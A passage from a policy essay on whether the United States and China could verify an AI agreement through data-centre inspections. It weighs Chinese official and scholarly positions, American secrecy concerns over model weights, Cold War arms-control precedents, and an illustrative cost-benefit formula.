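The Chinese government's statements are more general. According to Dong, Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI must remain "under human control". A year earlier, Premier Li Qiang had presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The National Institute for Public Policy sees the organisation as a rival to the British and American institutes that test advanced models. That is a hostile reading, but Beijing may well prefer inspectors from a body it helped to found. China already lets international inspectors into some civilian nuclear facilities, so it doesn't object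 to all inspection. But those facilities are much easier to isolate from other secrets than data centres are.

Chinese military writing, as McGuire describes it, suggests that Beijing would refuse inspections. A strategist who considers arms control a "struggle" would probably suspect that an American request for access was part of that struggle. But McGuire doesn't name the strategists or quote them at length, and their views on nuclear weapons may not match Beijing's policy on AI.

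Some Chinese scholars are more willing. In their joint paper, Shih and 11 colleagues, including Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong, say that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries. They add that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will require engagement with public authorities and industry. The Chinese scholars' participation shows that Chinese experts can discuss verification openly with Western colleagues, but officials will make the decision, and they have not yet committed themselves.

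Those officials' views could change. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's later book argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible. Gorbachev's rise changed what Moscow would accept.

### What Washington would have to show

American officials have worried about what inspections would reveal for as long as they have asked for them. In the 1920s they feared that inspectors would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman also cite a 1951 CIA report, which found that thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The report recommended limiting inspections to protect American information, even though there was no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

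Companies hold many of the most valuable secrets in AI. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it. An inspector who learned how a company trains its models could help a rival catch up, even without taking any files. The House committee that heard from Mark Beall in 2025 held a hearing in April 2026 called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Its members are unlikely to welcome Chinese monitoring equipment in an American laboratory.

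Chan (2026), a witness at that hearing, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, Beijing might lose little by accepting a cap on the most advanced models. An American hawk could then object that the United States would be opening its best laboratories to inspection in return for China giving up something it hardly wanted.

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* reports that Washington also restricts who may use the strongest American models, partly because officials suspect that Chinese users could use them to attack American infrastructure. If Washington won't let Chinese users query these models, it will be very reluctant to let a Chinese device record what the models do.

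The IFP recommendations would have Washington pursue both secrecy and verification. Besides preparing verification measures with China, officials would agree on common security rules to protect model weights from theft and test those rules in a government facility. These aims are compatible if the security engineers plan for inspection from the start. Otherwise they may build a site that keeps out Chinese spies but leaves the United States no safe way to prove anything to Chinese inspectors.

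The intelligence agencies and the military have the least reason to consent. Their work may share data centres with commercial customers, and they could not easily explain to an inspector why part of a site was off limits. They could push to scale back inspections, as similar agencies did in 1987, whatever the AI companies wanted.

### The same terms in Beijing and Washington

Coe and Vaynman expect closed countries to resist inspection more than open ones. Chinese analysts can learn a good deal about American AI from newspapers, company announcements and published research. American analysts have fewer such sources on Chinese AI, so they need inspectors more. Washington would therefore learn more than Beijing from equal access, except perhaps about the leading companies' training methods, where America has more to lose.

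The formula shows how this could prevent a deal. Suppose a Chinese official also has a *G* of 3 and an *L* of 10, but puts the chance of American cheating at 0.3 because it would be hard to keep secret. Suppose also that inspection costs China 4*d*², twice what it costs the United States. This official would accept any *d* up to 0.75, but the American hawk needs at least 0.81, so no level of inspection suits both, even though both would gain from restraint. If better filtering reduced China's cost to 3*d*², the official could accept even perfect detection, and a deal would become possible. The numbers are invented, but they show why reducing what a device reveals can be more useful than improving its detection.

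The arguments advocates use to win support for a deal in Washington can also make Beijing less willing to accept it. Advocates who want to please American hawks will stress that China cheats, that inspectors must go everywhere, and that America will negotiate from strength. A Chinese hawk who hears this will expect the inspectors to look for weaknesses as well as violations. Concessions that might reassure Beijing, such as excluding military sites or giving advance notice of visits, will look to American hawks like the loopholes they attacked in the Iran deal.

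Dong's phrase "proof, not promises" might be easier for both governments to accept. It is close to "verify, don't trust", but it applies to American companies as much as to Chinese ones. American officials could show that they accept this by offering an American data centre with no military work on site for the first joint trial, in which engineers from both countries would try to make the equipment leak information.
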